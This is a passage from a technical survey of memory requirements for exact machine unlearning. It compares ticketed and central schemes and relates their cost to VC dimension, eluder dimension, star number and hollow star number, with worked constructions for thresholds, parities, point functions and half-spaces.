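| One-dimensional thresholds | O(log N · log n) | O(log N + log n) | O(log α⁻¹(n)) |
| Products of d thresholds | O(d log N · log n) | O(d log N + log n) | O(log N + d log α⁻¹(n)) |
| Parities on d bits | O(d² log n) | O(d² + log n) | no scheme given |
| Point functions | no short encoding | no short encoding | O(log α⁻¹(n)) |

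The tree entry for products could be tighter, because a list of d thresholds takes only about log N bits. For parities, the best tickets still grow with log n. Ghazi and colleagues ask whether every class with a space-efficient ticketed scheme also has one whose space grows with n more slowly than any power of log n.

### Why the memory can't stay constant

Although α⁻¹(n) never exceeds 4 in practice, Ghazi and colleagues prove that the dependence on n can't be removed entirely for any class with at least two functions. As n grows without limit, central memory and ticket size can't both stay constant.

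The core of the proof is that, for any fixed alphabet, every infinite list of ever larger collections includes one that contains another. With one symbol this is obvious. With two, the counting argument above shows that the first collection limits how many can follow. For three or more, the proof reduces the alphabet step by step. It describes each collection by two numbers, the count of 1s and the count of everything else, and compares these pairs. One pair is at most another if neither of its numbers is larger than the corresponding number in the other pair. By a standard consequence of Ramsey's theorem, any infinite set with such an ordering contains either an infinite antichain, in which no two members are comparable, or an infinite chain, in which all are.

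- In an infinite antichain, treating all symbols other than 1 as the same symbol gives an infinite Sperner family with two symbols, which can't exist.
- In an infinite chain, the number of 1s never falls as the collections grow. If the other symbols of one collection were contained in those of a later one, the whole collection would be too. Removing the 1s therefore leaves an infinite Sperner family with one symbol fewer, and the argument starts again.

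Central memory cannot distinguish every dataset size, because C_s bits have only 2^C_s possible values and there are infinitely many sizes. By the pigeonhole principle, infinitely many sizes must share a value. Among those sizes, there are two, k < l, where the ticket collection for l people contains the collection for k people. Unlearn then gets identical inputs when all k people leave and when k of the l people leave with the same tickets. Only the first case leaves the dataset empty, so the correct answers differ and Unlearn must be wrong in at least one case.

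Any class with at least two functions contains the count-to-zero problem. Let h₁ be the predictor that Learn returns for an empty dataset, let h₂ be another function in the class, and let x be an input on which they disagree. Suppose the dataset is n copies of x, each with the label that h₂ gives it. While at least one copy remains, any ERM must give x that label. Once every copy has been deleted, exact unlearning must return h₁, which gives x the other label. The new predictor's label for x therefore shows whether any examples remain.

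This last step relies on repeated examples. Without repeats, a realizable dataset has at most |X| examples, so n can't grow without limit for a fixed class.

The theorem gives no rate of growth, so it does not exclude tickets that grow even more slowly than log α⁻¹(n). Ghazi and colleagues list a quantitative version as an open question. Older work on Dickson's lemma suggests what the answer might look like. The fact about fixed alphabets is a form of this lemma, which implies that every infinite list of k-tuples of natural numbers contains a tuple at least as large in every position as some earlier one. In *Ackermannian and Primitive-Recursive Bounds with Dickson's Lemma*, Figueira, Figueira and colleagues (2010) bound the length of lists that contain no such pair and whose entries grow at a limited rate. When the entries grow linearly, the maximum length is a primitive recursive function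 of the starting size for each fixed k, but has Ackermann-type growth when k varies.

The symbol counts in a size-indexing family satisfy the growth condition because each collection is only one ticket larger than the last. The bounds of Figueira and colleagues also allow each tuple to carry one of a fixed number of labels, which could represent the values of the central memory. With constant central memory, the number of symbols would then have to grow at least as fast as some inverse of an Ackermann-type function, which is roughly how it grows in the known construction. Ghazi and colleagues don't make this connection. The papers define their fast-growing functions differently, so comparing the two rates precisely would take more work.

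In the 2026 talk, Sekhari also named constant-size tickets for thresholds as an open question. The answer depends on how much central memory the learner may use. If central memory stays constant as n grows, the theorem rules out such tickets. Binary search needs no tickets but uses O(log |X| · log n) bits of central memory. The constructions above also allow a middle option, in which the learner records centrally which doubling each piece of the range falls into and so can reuse the same two symbols for every doubling. Each ticket then takes one bit, and the central memory is O(log |X| · log log n), or about 190 bits for 2^32 inputs and 2^20 examples.

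## Which concept classes allow cheap exact deletion

Ghazi and colleagues built a separate scheme for each class, and asked whether the VC dimension predicts which classes allow exact deletion with little memory. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, and it largely determines how many examples a learner needs. It is 1 for thresholds and for point functions, and d for parities on d bits. Their precise question was whether every class of VC dimension d has a ticketed scheme with memory polynomial in d, log n and log |X|.

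Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave a negative answer in 2025. They mainly study realizability testing, where the task is only to decide whether some function in the class fits the data without error.

### A small VC dimension is not enough

For any β between 0 and 1, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension at most 1/β + 1 for which testing needs memory of order n in a central scheme and order β · n^(1−β) in a ticketed scheme.

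For β = 1/2, the class has m functions. Its inputs are x₁ to x_m and a much smaller set of code inputs. Function i gives label 1 to xᵢ and to its own pair of code inputs, and label 0 to everything else. Each function gives label 1 to only three inputs, so the VC dimension is at most 3.

The dataset contains every code input with label 0. For each i, it also contains xᵢ with label 0 if the i-th bit of a secret string is 1. We then delete the two code inputs that belong to function i. Every other function still misclassifies a code input, so only function i can fit the remaining examples. It does so exactly when xᵢ is absent, so the test result reveals the i-th bit.

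Each function gets its own pair of code inputs, so four code inputs are enough for six functions and 1,449 are enough for 2^20. All the requests concern these 1,449 examples, so their tickets and the central memory must together hold 2^20 bits. The central memory or at least one ticket must therefore have more than 720 bits. If each function gets three code inputs instead of two, 186 code inputs are enough, the VC dimension is at most 4, and the bound rises to about 5,600 bits. Giving each function still more code inputs brings the bound closer to linear in n.

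Approximate unlearning doesn't help, because a test has only one right answer. If Unlearn may err with a constant probability below one half, the bounds shrink only by a constant factor.

The 2023 question was about ERMs on realizable data, whereas no function fits the full datasets in this proof. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues write that many of their results extend to ERMs, and they give reductions between the two tasks. For realizable data, one can also adapt the construction directly, using the spare from the lower bound for point functions:

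1. Choose the groups of code inputs so that no group lies inside the union of two others.
2. Pick one function at random as the spare, and leave its group and its own x out of the dataset. The spare is then the only function that fits.
3. Delete the group of function i. If xᵢ is absent, function i now fits as well, and the surviving examples don't indicate which of the two was the spare.

The rest of the argument is the same as for point functions, so Unlearn's answers again reveal the secret bits.

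To build suitable groups, take all polynomials of degree less than k over a finite field with q elements, and let each group record the values of one polynomial at 2k − 1 fixed points. Two polynomials agree on at most k − 1 of these points, so two groups can't cover a third. This gives q^k functions but only (2k − 1)q code inputs, so for fixed k the memory must grow like n^(1−1/k). The VC dimension is still at most 2k, so the answer to the original question is no.

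In the central model, a large VC dimension rules out exact testing with small memory. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that the memory must have at least as many bits as the VC dimension. This bound does not hold with tickets, as a later example shows.

### Eluder dimension and star number

Two other measures come closer to describing the cost of testing. Both depend on how much some examples reveal about the labels of others.

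The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of labelled examples in which the earlier examples never determine the label of the next input. For thresholds, one such sequence is (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) and so on. After inputs 1 to i are labelled 0, the threshold may lie at i or further right, so input i + 1 may still have either label. The sequence can include every input in X, so the eluder dimension is |X|.

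The star number of a concept class is the size of the largest dataset that some function in the class fits and that the class can still fit after any one label is flipped. For thresholds, it is 2. The examples (5,0) and (6,1) form such a dataset, since one threshold labels both inputs 0 and another labels both 1. Three examples are too many because two of them would share a label. If inputs 3 and 5 are both labeled 0, for example, the label of 3 can't be flipped alone, because any threshold that labels 3 as 1 also labels 5 as 1.

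Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the central memory for testing must be of order min(n, e), where e is the eluder dimension. On thresholds, the proof works as follows. Alice puts an example with label 1 at every input, and adds one with label 0 wherever her bit is 1. For the bits 1, 0, 1, her dataset is (1,1), (1,0), (2,1), (3,1), (3,0). Bob reads the bits from right to left:

| Bit | Bob deletes | Surviving examples | Realizable? | Bit read |
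|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | (1,1), (2,1) | (1,0), (3,1), (3,0) | no | 1 |
| Second | (1,1) and everything at 3 | (1,0), (2,1) | yes | 0 |
| First | everything at 2 and 3 | (1,1), (1,0) | no | 1 |

Bob can specify which examples to delete because he already knows the later bits. The eluder property ensures that the 0-labelled examples further left never determine the answer. With 2^20 examples, the central memory needs at least 524,288 bits.

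Ticket size has an upper bound in terms of the star number s. We can drop examples from a realizable dataset one at a time, as long as the set of functions that fit the data, called the version space, stays the same. When no more can be dropped, each remaining example excludes some function that fits all the others. The star number is the maximum size of such a dataset, so at most s examples remain. They determine the version space, so they can serve as a mergeable encoding for the tree scheme, which then uses tickets of O(s · log |Z| · log n) bits and one bit of central memory. For thresholds with 2^20 examples and 2^32 inputs, each ticket takes about 1,300 bits.

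The star number never exceeds the eluder dimension and may be much smaller, which separates the two models. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues credit the 2023 paper with the first example of this separation, which was for testing thresholds.

These bounds apply to testing, and the eluder dimension is a poor guide to the memory needed to find an ERM on realizable data. For example, binary search works for thresholds with about 700 bits of central memory, although the eluder dimension of thresholds is 2^32. Unlike a tester, binary search never has to deal with contradictory examples, because realizable data contains none.

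The eluder bound is also not always tight for testing. Parities on d bits have eluder dimension d, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that a central scheme needs order d² bits, even for datasets of O(d) examples. In 2025 they asked, as an open problem, whether memory polynomial in the eluder dimension, log |X| and log n always suffices in the central model.

### Why the star number does not settle the matter

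Classes with a small star number always have small tickets, but some classes with a large star number do too. Point functions, for example, have star number |X| − 1, because if we leave out one input and label the rest 0, we can flip any one label to 1 and some point function will still fit. Yet their tickets for ERMs on realizable data need only a few bits.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues illustrate testing itself with a class that contains every possible labelling of the inputs 1 to d and gives label 0 to all larger inputs. Its VC dimension is d, so its star number is at least d. A dataset fails the test if one of the first d inputs appears with both labels, or if a larger input has label 1.

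The learner lists these conflicts in order and stores the first ones centrally, with their label counts. The ticket for an example at a conflicting input contains the label counts for that input and for the next conflict on the list. To resolve a conflict, a request must include at least one example from it, and that example's ticket leads to the next conflict. Unlearn follows this chain until it reaches a conflict that the request leaves unresolved, or the end of the list.

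With 2^20 examples and 2^32 inputs, a ticket takes about 150 bits, even if d is 500,000. A central scheme would need at least 500,000 bits. The star number and the eluder dimension are both at least d here, so neither can give a general lower bound for tickets.

The two tasks can need very different amounts of memory for products of two thresholds. Suppose every point on the antidiagonal of an m × m grid is labeled 0. For each point, some product of thresholds labels that point 1 and the others 0, so the star number is at least m. (Slides from Sekhari's 2026 talk give the star number for products of d thresholds as d, which is too low.) The class is still mergeable with short encodings for ERMs on realizable data, because the learner can ignore negative examples. An encoding for testing must record which antidiagonal points have label 0, which takes m bits.

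With three thresholds, testing can't be done with small memory, even with tickets. On an m × m × m grid, place positive examples at (i, m, m), (m, i, m) and (m, m, i) for every i. The smallest function that fits them gives label 1 to every point at or above some corner, and deleting positive examples can move this corner to any point of the grid. Then place negative examples in a layer of points with the same coordinate sum, so that no point of the layer lies above another. If the corner moves to a point in the layer, the surviving examples are realizable exactly when there is no negative example at that point.

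The middle layer has about 3m²/4 points and can encode that many bits. But the requests involve only about 3m positive examples, so either their tickets or the central memory must have about m/4 bits (256 bits for m = 1,024). Tickets for ERMs on realizable data grow only with the logarithm of m.

### A limited number of deletions

Many of these lower bounds use requests that delete a large part of the dataset. If each request can delete at most k examples, a third measure, the hollow star number, gives an upper bound for central schemes. It is the size of the largest dataset that no function in the class fits, but that some function fits once any one example is removed. The measures compare as follows, where N is the number of possible inputs.

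| Class | VC dimension | Hollow star number | Star number | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 2 | N |
| Point functions | 1 | N | N − 1 | N − 1 |
| Parities on d bits | d | d + 1 | d | d |
| Products of two thresholds, side m | 2 | 3 | at least m | m² |
| Products of three thresholds, side m | 3 | 4 | at least about 3m²/4 | m³ |

A dataset that isn't realizable contains an unrealizable core of at most h examples, where h is the hollow star number. For thresholds, this core could be the pair (4,1) and (6,0). Deleting one example can make the dataset realizable only if that example is in the core, so the learner needs to store at most h examples whose deletion would help.

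For k deletions, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues repeat the argument. After the first deletion, the remaining examples have another core, again with at most h choices, and so on, so there are at most about h^k minimal sets of examples whose deletion repairs the dataset. The learner stores all these sets, and Unlearn checks whether the request contains one of them. The central memory is O(h^k · k · log |Z|) bits, which depends on n only through k.

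The main application is to half-spaces, the functions that label all points on one side of a hyperplane as 1. In d dimensions, their hollow star number is at most d + 2, while their star number and eluder dimension are infinite unless the inputs come from a finite set.

The memory still grows quickly with k. Suppose there is one positive example on each of the d coordinate axes, at distance 1 from the origin. The secret is a set of negative examples, each at the average of d − k of these points. After a request deletes k positive examples, any half-space that fits the remaining d − k must also give their average label 1, so a negative example there makes the data unrealizable. Every other negative example is an average that includes at least one deleted point, so a half-space can still exclude all of them. Each request reveals one bit of the secret, and there are C(d, k) possible requests,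 the number of ways to choose k items from d.

The paper's theorems are more precise than its summaries, which give the lower bound for both models as d^k in some places and d^(k−1) in another. Central memory must be of order C(d, k), which grows like d^k for fixed k. The bound for tickets is smaller by a factor of d, because the requests involve d different tickets, so it grows like d^(k−1). For d = 100 and k = 3, a central scheme needs about 161,700 bits, and tickets need on the order of 1,600.

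The problem also arises with typical data, since Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a similar bound for examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution, if k may be larger by a factor of order log d. The VC dimension also fails as a criterion when k is limited, because the requests in their first construction delete only a constant number of examples.

They also asked whether tickets could handle any number of deletions with memory polynomial in h^h, log |Z| and log n. The products of three thresholds show that this is impossible in general. These classes have hollow star number h = 4 for every m, and log |Z| and log n grow only with log m. But the tickets or the central memory must grow in proportion to m.

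### What counts as memory

Two papers from October 2026 count stored information differently. Radić and colleagues consider an unlearner that receives only the trained model and the deleted examples, so anything else it needs must be stored in the model. Their bounds depend on both the learning algorithm and the concept class, and also cover approximate unlearning.

Collisions between datasets that training can't tell apart are especially severe for hard-margin support vector machines, which choose the separating hyperplane furthest from the data. Deleting one example from two such datasets can leave their retrained weights arbitrarily far apart. Even an approximate guarantee then fails if the unlearner must also leave the model nearly unchanged when nobody requests a deletion. If a bounded number of examples can identify any function in the class, collisions occur for every ERM learner that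 stores only its predictor, once the dataset is large enough. Thresholds meet this condition because two neighbouring examples with different labels identify a threshold. Binary search avoids collisions only because it also stores error counts.

To measure how much a model must memorise, Radić and colleagues go through the possible requests in some order. For each request, they count the information in the retrained model that the earlier retrained models did not provide. The sum, minus an allowance for approximation, is a lower bound on the information the model must contain about its training data. Counting only new information matters because many requests on a threshold dataset reveal the same next boundary point.

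*Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) counts as retained information everything that Unlearn can read, including tickets and copies held elsewhere. For a ticketed scheme, this total would include all n tickets as well as the central memory.

Their paper deals with systems that remove near-duplicates before training. Suppose records a, b and c come in that order, and b resembles both a and c, but a and c don't resemble each other. Under the rule they study, every record blocks later ones that resemble it, even if it is excluded, so only a enters training. If someone deletes b, exact unlearning must add c, so deleting a record the model was never trained on can change the model. In a test on 1,001 records from the AskUbuntu forum, deleting an excluded record admitted another at 13 of 51 similarity cutoffs.

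If the total number of deletions is limited, the system can discard records that can never enter training. For example, if five records block c and only four more deletions are allowed, the system can discard c. Raising the limit by one can sharply increase the memory required. Jayraj and colleagues construct data for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, in which every excluded candidate has b + 1 blockers. The system needs no private information about the candidates if at most b deletions are allowed, but needs all of it if b + 1 are allowed. For 16 candidates with 1,024 private bits each, the requirement rises from zero to 16,384 bits.

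A weaker guarantee avoids part of this overhead. In 2025, Linda Lu, Ayush Sekhari and Karthik Sridharan proposed system-aware unlearning, which protects against an attacker who can obtain only what the system stores, rather than all the remaining data. Their algorithm for linear classification trains on and stores only a small selection of the data. Deleting an unselected example requires no work. Deleting a selected one requires updating the selection, but the system does not have to determine which other examples a fresh selection would have included.
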